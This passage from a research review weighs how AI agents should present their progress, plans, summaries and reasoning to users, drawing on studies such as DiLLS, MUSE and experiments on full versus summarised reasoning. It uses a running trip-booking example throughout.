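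In the interviews, people wanted a lot of detail at first and less as the assistant proved itself. "With more trust, it can say less", one participant said. A new user has no past results to go on, so each update is evidence that the assistant has understood the request. After many successful trips, the results provide that evidence, and hearing about every step becomes a nuisance.

Participants wanted the detail back when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. They were happy to let the assistant choose a fast-food restaurant, but wanted it to check with them before contacting people or sending emails. They disagreed about whether it should talk over music or in front of passengers, and many wanted a mute button. Participants expressed these preferences after about an hour with a scripted assistant, and Kirmayr and colleagues did not observe anyone using one for weeks. The researchers also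 doubt that constant updates would suit agents that work for many minutes, which fits the overload that Shome and colleagues observed.

An interface could automatically adjust how much it shows. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a model that estimates a person's trust from whether they follow advice, and their workload from how quickly they respond. Software then uses these estimates to set the amount of information displayed. The researchers reported that this could improve the joint performance of person and machine.

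But a user who accepts everything may have good reason to trust the agent, or may have stopped checking. The 2018 review notes that highly reliable systems can lead people to trust them too much. If the display shrinks with every success, the user will see the least when a rare error occurs. Fifty successful flight searches are also weak evidence that the agent will handle its first payment correctly, because a payment is a different kind of task.

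### Does approving a plan lead to well-placed trust?

A plan is the clearest statement of intent an agent can offer, and changing it before work starts takes almost no effort. If the case for showing intent is right, people who help shape the plan should be better at judging when to trust the agent.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

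Taking part in planning did not by itself lead people to trust the right plans. They tended to trust plausible plans, even flawed ones. The agents did well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. Kirmayr and colleagues, who cite the experiment, add that taking part substantially increases people's cognitive load and that people sometimes override accurate output. Editing can therefore make a good plan worse.

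Flaws in a plan are hard to spot because a bad plan can consist of sensible steps. "Check that the total is under $900" looks like a safeguard, but the agent would mark it as done using the incomplete figure of $832. To object, the traveller would have to foresee that the figure might leave something out. A request to pay $412 to a named airline gives them something more specific to judge, but it comes later, when there is less time to change the plan.

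This result weakens the claim that showing intent is enough, but not the argument about timing. A plan preview still lets users correct misunderstandings about what they want, such as how important the opening session is. It is less useful for finding facts that neither the user nor the agent has checked.

### Keeping approvals for consequential steps

Supporters of approvals can reply that an agent should ask only before steps that are costly or hard to reverse. Kirmayr's participants made much the same distinction. In the trip, the agent could search for flights and check the calendar without asking, but would need approval before paying. The user would get fewer requests and so have more reason to read each one carefully.

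Some evidence suggests that people take more care when the stakes are high. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants checked the advice more on high-risk missions and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. They also reported a higher workload, which seems acceptable at a few important moments. However, people may not ask for the information they need. When Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose between a simple and a fuller display for each mission, people chose the fuller one 41% of the time. They did so more often for missions that seemed difficult, but no more often for those labelled high-risk. An approval request should therefore show the important details without waiting for the user to open them.

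Someone also has to decide which steps are consequential. A fixed rule can catch every payment, but it is harder to write a rule that catches emails committing the user to something. If a language model makes the decision, it can miss a risky step, and the agent will go ahead without asking the user. Steps that look harmless can also add up, as when an agent makes several small purchases that each fall below the limit for approval.

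The timing and content of the request matter as much as the rule that triggers it. If the agent asked only "Pay the airline $412?", a careful traveller would agree and learn about the hotel taxes only after paying. A better design would hold both bookings until the agent had the hotel's final price, then show the full $917 against the $900 limit. The traveller could still switch to the cheaper flight because neither payment would have gone through.

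## The case for summaries with detail on demand

An approval request such as "Trip total $917, limit $900" is a summary. It gives the traveller two facts from a run and leaves out the rest, so that they can decide in seconds. Supporters of layered displays would present the whole run this way, with a short overview first and finer levels of detail that the user needs to open only where something looks wrong.

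The argument starts with users' limited attention. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the logs of multi-agent systems often run to hundreds of messages. At ten seconds each, 300 messages would take 50 minutes to read, and the traveller could probably book the trip by hand in less time. In practice, most people would read only parts of a full log, and haphazardly.

Even someone who reads the log can miss what matters. If an agent skips a step in its plan, the log has no line for the missing step. A logged failure may be harmless because a later action corrected it. In the trip log, the first payment request is marked "failed" although the charge had gone through, and a reader has to combine five events to see that there was only one charge. A good summary would read "Flight paid once, $412, after a lost connection".

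For this argument to work, a summary has to help people find a failure more often than reading the log themselves would, in the time they are willing to spend. It doesn't have to be complete.

### Three layers for developers

Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems. All eight found it hard to get an overview from logs, and some took notes or reconstructed the agents' plans by hand. The researchers then built DiLLS, which sorts a finished run into three layers. The top layer lists each plan and its actions, and marks each action completed, failed or not started. The middle layer describes the operations within an action, and the bottom layer holds the log.

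In an experiment, 12 developers diagnosed two runs that had ended in wrong answers, one with DiLLS and one with a plain chronological log. In 20 minutes they reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. DiLLS helped most with unworkable plans and skipped actions, which people can find only by comparing the plan with what happened.

One participant used it as supporters of layered displays would hope. She noticed that the agents had counted a step as progress, although they had found the same web address as before and still lacked the information they needed. She opened the detail and concluded that the agents had ignored their earlier attempt when judging their progress.

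However, the researchers had no list of true failures to check the reports against, so some of the 3.67 reported failures may be false alarms. Every run had failed, so the experiment couldn't test whether DiLLS would make people reject correct answers. Participants were more confident with DiLLS (4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.42) and agreed with one another more often. They may have agreed because they were right, or because they all looked where the display marked failures.

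### How MUSE condenses a run

While DiLLS summarises a run after it has failed, *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a run still in progress, for people who may never have built an agent. It is an agent that watches another agent do data science, such as cleaning a company's records and training a model to predict which customers will leave.

MUSE records five kinds of event: reasoning text, tool calls, code, signals (such as errors) and intermediate results. When the data-science agent finishes a stage, it prints a marker with the stage's name. MUSE splits the stream of events at these markers, so each chunk covers one stage and MUSE doesn't need a model to detect where a stage ends. However, the summary of a stage appears only after the stage is over. If the trip assistant worked this way, the traveller would read about the payment only after it had gone through, unless the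 assistant also asked for approval first.

A language model then describes each chunk at five levels, and the user moves between them with a slider. The right-hand column is an invented example that applies the levels to the flight payment.

| Level | What MUSE shows | Flight payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The stage's title | Flight payment |
| 2 | A summary of what the stage achieved | Paid the airline $412 |
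| 3 | The sub-steps in order | Requested payment, lost the connection, requested it again, got a receipt |
| 4 | Detailed actions, with files, commands and settings | Both requests for order 118, and the receipt |
| 5 | Code, commands and tool outputs | The full requests and replies |

MUSE also checks each chunk for suspicious behaviour, such as a mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its results. It uses rules that Chen and colleagues developed from 20 data-science tasks and earlier research on agents' mistakes. The model that applies the rules is instructed not to give a warning when the evidence is weak.

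MUSE shows each warning on the stage it concerns. In one example, the agent had deleted every row with a missing value, which removed the early part of each product's sales history. Users can ask why the warning appeared, open the line of code that caused it and choose from several suggested repairs. They can also drag a summary into the chat to ask about it, or highlight a figure and have MUSE recalculate it.

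### The MUSE experiment

Chen and colleagues divided 15 people, from fields including finance, botany and computer science, into three groups of five. Each person had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting delivery times for food orders. One group saw raw logs, another saw a three-layer display modelled on DiLLS, and the third used MUSE. The layered display had the same kind of warnings as MUSE, but no buttons for acting on them.

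The researchers counted a task as a success if the agent's program ran and they found no mistakes in how it prepared the data or trained and tested its model. The rows that split the results by expertise come from the outcomes listed for each participant.

| | Raw logs | DiLLS-style layers | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 26 min | 19 min | 17 min |
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
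| Successes by people with agent expertise | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Successes by everyone else | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

People took 35% less time with MUSE than with raw logs, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). They took 9% less time with MUSE than with the DiLLS-style layers, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.875), and they were no more accurate. The experiment therefore supports layered displays over raw logs, but gives little reason to prefer five levels to three. It also can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the warnings, because the raw-log group had neither.

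All seven failures were on tasks that reached the 30-minute limit, so these people probably ran out of time. The traveller, however, might accept a wrong booking within a minute. We can learn little from the success rates about how well a summary protects against that.

The difference by expertise is the result most relevant to end users. People with expertise succeeded with every display, while the others rarely succeeded with raw logs but usually did with either kind of summary. However, only three people in each group lacked expertise.

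Participants' confidence did not match their accuracy. The raw-log group was more confident than the layered group, although it succeeded about half as often. MUSE users were the most confident, which seems reasonable because they succeeded nine times in ten, but they did no better than the less confident layered group.

The warnings were less useful than readers might infer from the success rates. MUSE users resolved an average of 2.8 warnings each and the layered group resolved 0.8, out of more than seven per person in both groups. Even so, 18 of the 20 tasks passed the researchers' check, so many of the warnings may have concerned minor problems.

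People also tended to act on warnings about problems that were easy to fix. They asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about method, such as testing a model on only one split of the data, which the data-science agent's instructions had told it to do. Over half of all warnings concerned unchecked assumptions about the structure of the data, but warnings that called for knowledge of the data led to only two revisions and one question. A traveller might likewise add a missing seat choice but ignore a warning about a price they can't judge.

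### What small samples of technical users can show

AgentGUI also did well in its small study, where eight people answered questions faster and more accurately with it than with the agent's own dashboard. One person scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would rise from 80% to about 84%. People saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how long the agent spent on each activity (59 seconds). Zhao and colleagues had built views for both topics, so the study shows how much a display can help when its designer has anticipated the user's question.

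Small samples can reveal large effects but can't measure them precisely. Even a gap as large as the one between five and nine successes out of ten in the MUSE experiment would arise by chance about one time in seven if the displays made no difference. Pooling the results for both kinds of summary and comparing them with raw logs gives firmer evidence, since chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about one time in forty. Both calculations treat the tasks as independent, but each person did two, so the real uncertainty is greater.

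The participants' backgrounds also limit these findings. All 12 people in the DiLLS experiment had built multi-agent systems, and AgentGUI is a tool for researchers and developers. People with this experience can often tell a harmless retry from a real failure and know what a log should contain. The MUSE participants were closer to end users, but watching the agent was their only job for up to an hour. These studies suggest that summaries help people who have set aside time to inspect a run. We can't infer from them how often a traveller glancing at a phone would open a second level of detail.

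Users might not open the detail when it matters. In the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people chose the fuller display no more often for high-risk missions than for lower-risk ones.

### Choosing what to open, and when

Mor Vered and colleagues at the University of Melbourne tested whether people should control which explanations they see. Their paper appears in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a set of workshop papers from OZCHI, an Australian conference on human-computer interaction. They asked 36 students to supervise uncrewed vehicles in a simulation. An agent recommended two plans, and the students had to pick the better one or reject both.

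The agent's explanation had three parts: what it had perceived, what it had inferred from that, and what it predicted. In one version, people could open any part in any order. In the other, they went through the parts in a fixed order. They were right 55% of the time when they could choose and 51% when they couldn't, not a significant difference (p = 0.31). When they could choose, they were also about 15% faster and trusted the agent slightly more.

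The paper concludes that choice lowered workload, but it reports only response times, which are indirect evidence of effort. The experiment didn't test a display that showed all three parts at once. The results support letting people skip explanations they don't need, but are weaker evidence for hiding detail by default.

Users may also want different information at different times. In the study by Liang and colleagues, 14 people designed prototypes of an agent that ordered from a coffee chain's website. One had the agent describe every action as fully as possible, then found that it produced "way too much text". Participants found the agent's reasoning more useful after a run than during it, although the paper quotes only one person saying so. While the agent was running, that person couldn't tell whether it was thinking, had already chosen a drink or was waiting for the page to load. A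 short status message would have made this clearer than more reasoning.

Another participant's prototype showed too little, displaying only the names of actions, such as a click or a scroll. When the participant asked for drinks with oat milk, the agent went through the menu one category at a time, and the participant couldn't work out its strategy or tell if it was working properly. One line, such as "Checking each category for oat milk", would have explained the strategy. A useful overview needs to give the purpose of a group of actions. The full reasoning can wait until the user has a result to question, except for a payment, where the user needs to see the reasons before approving it.

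### What coding agents condense or hide

Several coding agents already show summaries by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code collapses a series of calls to an outside tool into one line, such as "Called slack 3 times", and pressing Ctrl+O opens a detailed transcript. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced in its release notes that summaries of the model's reasoning would be off by default in interactive sessions, though users could restore them with a setting.

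OpenAI's Codex shows condensed summaries of its reasoning. By default the model sets their length, but users can ask for short bullet points instead (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Output Control*). Experiments comparing full and summarised reasoning are needed to find out which helps users more.

Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a design document for the coding agent Qwen Code, analyses a competitor that also starts in a compact mode. The competitor shows approval requests in a separate layer, so the compact mode can't hide them. It also displays a hint that long tool outputs can be expanded, but not for work done by helper agents, so users get less help finding detail about the work they see least.

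Some users objected strongly when an update in early 2026 made Claude Code show lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of the names of the files it was reading. According to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, developers wanted the names for security checks, for reviewing a session later, and for stopping the agent early when it read the wrong files. The head of Claude Code defended the change as a simplification and pointed to a verbose mode, which some users found far too verbose. Anthropic then changed that mode to show file paths without the full reasoning, in effect adding a level of detail between the summary and the full output.

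"Read 3 files" is a poor summary because it omits the file names, which would reveal a mistake. Researchers who study how people search for information call cues about what lies behind a link "information scent". A line without such cues gives the user no reason to open it. "Called the payment tool twice" gives a stronger cue, because a traveller who expected one payment would want to know why there were two calls. Collapsed lines are a particular problem for people who use screen readers, because they can't glance at a detail and move on.

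Other complaints concern hidden reasoning. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on workshops in London. Some developers there felt shut out of runs that lasted hours or days, and noted that Claude Code no longer displayed its reasoning as it worked. But users also complain about too much text, or text that is hard to follow. In August, The Daily Claude (2026) reported that the loudest complaint in two user forums was that people couldn't read what the latest model wrote. Anthropic released a "Concise" style the same day.

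These complaints came mainly from developers, and people who complain online may not represent most users. Still, the complaints are compatible, because a display can use fewer words and keep more of the facts that people check, such as file names, amounts and recipients.

### When the summary leaves out the failure

The most serious objection is that a summary can leave out the step that failed. Users who open the detail only where something looks wrong won't open it for a failure that the overview omits. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can introduce errors when it summarises a run. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the reader has nothing on the screen to question.

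Suppose the airline's payment tool had not recognised the repeated request and had charged the traveller twice. "Paid the airline $412" would still sound right. The traveller could see both requests at level 3, but if they stopped at level 2, they would lose $412 without knowing it.

The kinds of errors that current agents make increase this risk. Chen and colleagues found that the agents in their experiment rarely crashed or made simple coding mistakes. More often, they produced results that looked complete but rested on questionable assumptions. These errors don't trigger a failure signal that could be included in a summary.

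Supporters reply that every line of a summary should link to its evidence. Links don't guarantee that a summary is true, but they make false lines easier to catch. MUSE connects each step, at every level, to the code and log entries behind it. In the trip example, "Hotel: $420 for three nights" could open a screenshot of the page where the agent found the price. The traveller could check the figure in one click instead of searching through hundreds of messages. If a line had no supporting record, the interface could label it as the model's own statement.

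A link can't lead users to a step that the summary leaves out. Software could find these omissions by checking that every event in the log belongs to some line of the summary. Ordinary code could also copy the most important records straight to the overview, without a model deciding whether they matter. If the interface listed every charge that the payment tool recorded, the traveller would see two charges of $412.

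Even this would not reveal the hotel taxes, which appear nowhere in the log. To show that they are missing, the designer would need to require a line for the hotel's final price including taxes, and have the interface show "not found" until an agent had opened the page that lists it.

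## Whether reading a model's reasoning improves understanding

A traveller who sees "Hotel total including taxes: not found" might open the agent's reasoning to learn why. They could find that the agent took its price from a search page and never opened the final one. They could also find a clear, confident paragraph saying that $420 is the full price for three nights, although the agent never found the total. If reading the reasoning informs people, they should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones afterwards, whereas if it only impresses them, they will accept more of both.

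The experiments on this question use a single assistant that answers one question at a time, such as a logic problem or a hiring decision, and nothing happens in the outside world while people read. This makes the effect of the text easier to isolate, but the results may not apply to an agent that works for twenty minutes with several tools.

### Ten law-school admission problems

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of full reasoning against summaries. The researchers asked 559 people in the United States to solve ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each problem appeared beside a chat window with an AI assistant, which people had to consult at least once before answering. One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw its full reasoning followed by a button that revealed the answer, and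 the third saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The researchers had predicted that both full and summarized reasoning would raise scores.

| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
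| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People shown the full reasoning solved fewer problems than people shown only the answer (d = −0.54). A summary of the reasoning made no detectable difference. The published figures imply an interval for the summary's effect of about 0.4 fewer to 0.2 more problems solved, so any benefit is probably small. Yet people shown either the full reasoning or the summary trusted the assistant more than people shown only the answer (d of about 0.3).

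Participants who saw the full reasoning overestimated their scores by 0.70 problems more than those who saw only the answer. The two groups gave almost identical estimates, but those who saw the reasoning did worse without noticing. They also didn't report a higher workload, although their sessions took 51 minutes on average instead of 43, partly because they had extra questions to answer.

In all three groups, people's estimates of their own scores barely correlated with their actual scores (about 0.1 in each group). Those who said they take care to plan and check their thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

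### Scoring confidence with the Brier score

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fernandes and colleagues evaluated these ratings with the Brier score, which treats confidence as a forecast of being right. For n answers it is

BS = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is completely sure of every right answer and gives every wrong one no chance scores 0.

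Suppose a person reports 80% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right. Each right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each wrong one contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. The score would have been 0.24 if the person had reported 60% each time, and 0.34 if they had reported 80% but got only five right.

The average scores were 0.289 with the answer only, 0.296 with the summary and 0.342 with the full reasoning. The score with the full reasoning was reliably worse than the other two, which did not reliably differ from each other. All three averages were worse than the 0.25 a person would score by reporting 50% every time.

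The worked example suggests that the group that solved fewer problems had a worse score because it was about as confident as the others. Average confidence was between 81% and 83% in all three groups. Seeing the full reasoning did not clearly change how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In each group, they were only about 5 to 7 percentage points more confident when they were right.

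### How far the result depends on the design

The group with full reasoning used gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model that shows its whole reasoning, because GPT-5, which the other two groups used, provides only summaries. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored the same, but two models can make equally many mistakes and still differ in how clear their writing is or how convincing their mistakes are. The group's lower scores might be due to the length of the reasoning or to gpt-oss-20b's way of writing.

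The button is another difference. The researchers meant the pause it created to encourage people to work out their own answer, and argue that this should have helped. But the button also let people move on without seeing the model's answer. No group saw the full reasoning with the answer already on the screen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the button.

Finally, the models were right on only five of the ten problems. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 5, and the full-reasoning group scored closest to that. A display that encourages people to follow the assistant will lower their scores if the assistant is often wrong, but could raise them if it is right nine times in ten. So the experiment is a poor guide to how much reasoning from a reliable assistant would help on average.

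Comparing the group that saw the summary with the group that saw only the answer avoids the first two issues, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. In this comparison, the experiment's clearest finding is that the summary group trusted the assistant more but solved no more problems. However, only the summary group answered three questions about the reasoning after every problem, which might have affected their ratings.

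### Separating right answers from wrong ones

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. The 125 participants, divided into five groups of 25, had a high-school education. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam was correct. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves.

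| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper, people who read the full reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones, so they judged more answers correctly overall (60.4% compared with 53.8%). These figures don't support the paper's claim that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. That description fits the one-sided argument better, since people who read it accepted more answers of both kinds. Still, full reasoning didn't help people catch errors, and they accepted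 more than half of the wrong answers. With 25 people in a group, all these differences are imprecise.

This seems to conflict with the LSAT experiment, in which full reasoning lowered scores. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps people who have nothing else to go on but distracts those who could work out the answer themselves. When Palod's participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 47% of answers correctly when shown only the answer and 59% when shown the full reasoning. When they said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% and 64%. The second comparison probably rests on few judgements, because the researchers had chosen problems that participants were unlikely to know.

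### When the user knows something the assistant doesn't

One argument for showing reasoning is that users can correct it with facts the agent lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and the correct decision came from a formula that gave most weight to personality fit. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw the assistant's recommendation, and made a final decision, earning $0.075 for each correct one.

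For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the assistant saw the rating for personality fit. For the other 20, only the participants saw it, and the researchers told them the assistant didn't have it. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another read brief reasoning, and a third read a longer version with three lines of argument that all led to the same recommendation.

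| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the assistant, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the assistant, other 20 | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group sensibly relied less on the assistant once they knew more than it did. But their agreement with it fell by about 11 points without reasoning and only about 9 points with either brief or extensive reasoning. They also gained less from the extra rating when they had read reasoning (p = 0.042 for brief and 0.002 for extensive). The length of the reasoning made no clear difference. In the LSAT experiment, trust was also about equal with full reasoning and summaries. Shortening the reasoning may therefore save time without making people more critical.

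The effect is smaller than the paper's title suggests. A gap of 3.2 points is about two-thirds of one decision out of 20. Part of the gap may come from a better start, because reasoning slightly improved people's accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when following the assistant was usually the right choice.

The traveller is often in a similar position. Suppose the conference organiser has emailed them that the opening session has moved to the afternoon, so the $365 flight would now arrive in time. The agent's reason for choosing the $412 flight ("lands before the opening session") still sounds good, and a traveller who reads it may be a little slower to take the schedule change into account.

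### Flawed reasons and confident wording

Unlike the hiring experiment, *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied the quality of the reasoning. Each of its 68 participants checked answers to six factual questions. The reasoning contained a deliberate flaw in half the cases, and it ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. Some participants saw the reasoning immediately, some after a short delay, and some only if they clicked a button.

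People accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the same answers when it was flawed. This shows that readers noticed some of the flaws, but not that noticing them led to better decisions. In the published example, the answer correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. A reader who spots that mistake and rejects the answer has made the wrong decision.

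The closing sentence had a slightly larger effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the assistant sounded sure, 91% when it added no closing sentence and 84% when it sounded unsure. Trust and confidence followed the same pattern. The sentence was unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, so participants who relied on it were responding to tone. Expressing doubt could still be useful if the assistant did so when its answers were less reliable.

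The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference. Acceptance was 89% when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% when it appeared after a delay and 88% when people had to click a button to see it. Each group had only about 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### When the layout helps people find the faulty step

All these experiments showed reasoning mainly as plain text, so supporters of showing it can argue that the layout is at fault. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for them. It gave 125 university students ten worked solutions to school maths problems and asked them to find any error. Some students read the solutions as plain text. Others could go through them step by step, with matching colours for each quantity, or saw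 them as simplified program code or as diagrams.

| | Plain text | Step by step | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |

The second row is the stronger evidence, because it is hard to name the faulty step by luck. The first row has a serious weakness because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. Each student saw only one sound solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether these layouts make people reject good reasoning. The results show that some ways of presenting reasoning are better than others, but they can't show whether reasoning is better than none, because every group was given reasoning.

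*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) used the same collection of maths problems, with half the solutions right and half wrong. It compared ordinary reasoning with a structured version that divided the reasoning into self-contained steps, each with its goal and assumptions, and let people click to see which earlier steps it relied on. The 80 participants rated the structured version easier to use (6.09 compared with 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 compared with 5.43). But they judged 62% of solutions correctly with it and 68% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The structured reasoning was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer layout.

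An experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, presented the same content in two formats. Its 204 participants answered a question, read the assistant's reasoning and could then change their answer. Some read text with headings and bullet points, while others saw a graph of short claims joined by lines that marked support or objection. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in 5 of 15 questions. On hard verbal problems, people who saw the graph followed wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often than those who read text, and corrected it 18 points more often.

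On visual puzzles, where people had to complete a pattern of shapes, the graph made their judgements worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that its abstract claims were hard to compare with the picture. On both types of task, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse judgements.

Highlighting has a similar drawback. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could make wrong ones more persuasive.

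A good layout can also help people understand a model's reasoning text without helping them judge its answer. In *ReTrace* (2025), people who saw a visual overview of the reasoning understood its organisation better than people who read the raw text. Both groups judged about as well, with 89% to 94% of answers judged correctly across the displays, because the questions were easy. Even people who understand the text well may learn little about the model from it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), people who were asked which step had influenced a later one were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

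### Why reasoning might impress more than it informs

Researchers have proposed several explanations. One is processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that they have understood something or that it is true. For example, a clear paragraph about the hotel price can leave the traveller feeling that the price has been checked.

Fernandes and colleagues looked for this effect with a mediation analysis, which tests whether one measure could account for the link between two others. People who saw reasoning rated the interaction as more interesting and exciting, and higher ratings went with greater overestimation of their own scores. Trust did not predict overestimation once the researchers controlled for these ratings. They interpret the result as a sign of fluency, but they didn't vary how easy the text was to read. They also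 collected the ratings after the test, so people may have enjoyed the interaction more because they thought they had done well.

Palod and colleagues found a related pattern: people accepted 87% of answers when they rated the full reasoning as helpful and 36% when they rated it as unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Fluency, or how easily the reasoning reads, could explain this, but people may also call reasoning helpful because they already agree with the answer. Sun and colleagues varied the assistant's tone, which is separate from fluency.

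Another explanation is anchoring, in which a starting point pulls later judgements towards it. Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in a workshop version of *Explaining Too Much?*, suggest that the early steps of an argument may settle a reader's view before the conclusion appears. That could explain why the button in their experiment didn't protect people. None of these studies tested the idea directly, for example by moving a persuasive but wrong step from the beginning to the end.

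Some of the evidence for anchoring concerns people's first impression of a system rather than the first lines of an explanation. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths early went on to make more errors. A traveller whose agent handles the flight search well might likewise check the hotel less carefully.

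People may also read the model's reasoning instead of attempting the problem themselves. In the LSAT experiment, 35% of those who saw full reasoning described the assistant as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of those who saw summaries. 21% of the full-reasoning group and 29% of the summary group said they had worked out an answer first and then compared it with the assistant's. These figures are self-reported and don't show how either habit affected scores.

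The hiring experiment weakens the last two explanations. Participants made their own decision before seeing the assistant's, so its reasoning couldn't have set their starting point or replaced their first attempt, yet showing the reasoning still increased agreement. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that anchoring was not responsible, although an early step could still have influenced how people read the rest of the text. They didn't test fluency. Wang and colleagues also had every group answer first, so their experiment can't show whether answering first helps. Zhou and colleagues and Schröppel compared layouts without testing any of the three explanations.

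The workshop paper also suggests that long reasoning may use up the attention people need to judge it. Participants in all three groups of the full LSAT experiment reported about the same workload, which counts against this explanation, although people may not notice when they are overloaded.

### What carries over to longer agent runs

The rise in trust is the finding most likely to apply to agents, because it appeared with both logic problems and hiring decisions, and with both short and long reasoning, and an agent's trace contains plenty of similar text. Kirmayr and colleagues saw a small rise in trust when their in-car assistant reported its steps, but the assistant would otherwise have been silent during that time, which may explain part of the rise.

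The success of clear layouts may not transfer easily to agents. A maths problem contains every fact a reader needs to check each step, but the traveller has not seen the hotel's final page. An agent's trace can help by including tool results and screenshots alongside the reasoning. People in these experiments were not shown such records, and Schröppel lists tool use among the settings that still need testing.

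The length of the reasoning is likely to be a bigger problem for people using agents. In the LSAT experiment, about 10% of the people who saw full reasoning found it a burden, and one asked the assistant to "dumb it down". They read the reasoning for one problem at a time, while an agent may write a similar passage before each tool call.

Agents also give users more chances to respond. The hiring managers couldn't reply to the recommendation they received, but a traveller can interrupt a run to mention the email about the opening session. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest testing assistants that ask for such knowledge before they recommend anything. Fernandes and colleagues propose asking people for their own view while the model is still working. A booking agent could ask "What should the total include?" before it shows its reasoning about the hotel. A traveller who had just typed "taxes" would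 then know to look for taxes in that reasoning.

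## Visual cues compared with written explanations

Advocates of visual cues (avatars, icons, colours, highlights, lights and movement) argue that people can take them in at a glance, even when busy, with little or no reading. A cue can also appear right by the thing it refers to, so users don't have to match a sentence in a log with a figure on a page. For example, an interface could put an amber triangle next to a hotel price so that a traveller doesn't have to read through the agent's reasoning to find a mention of taxes.

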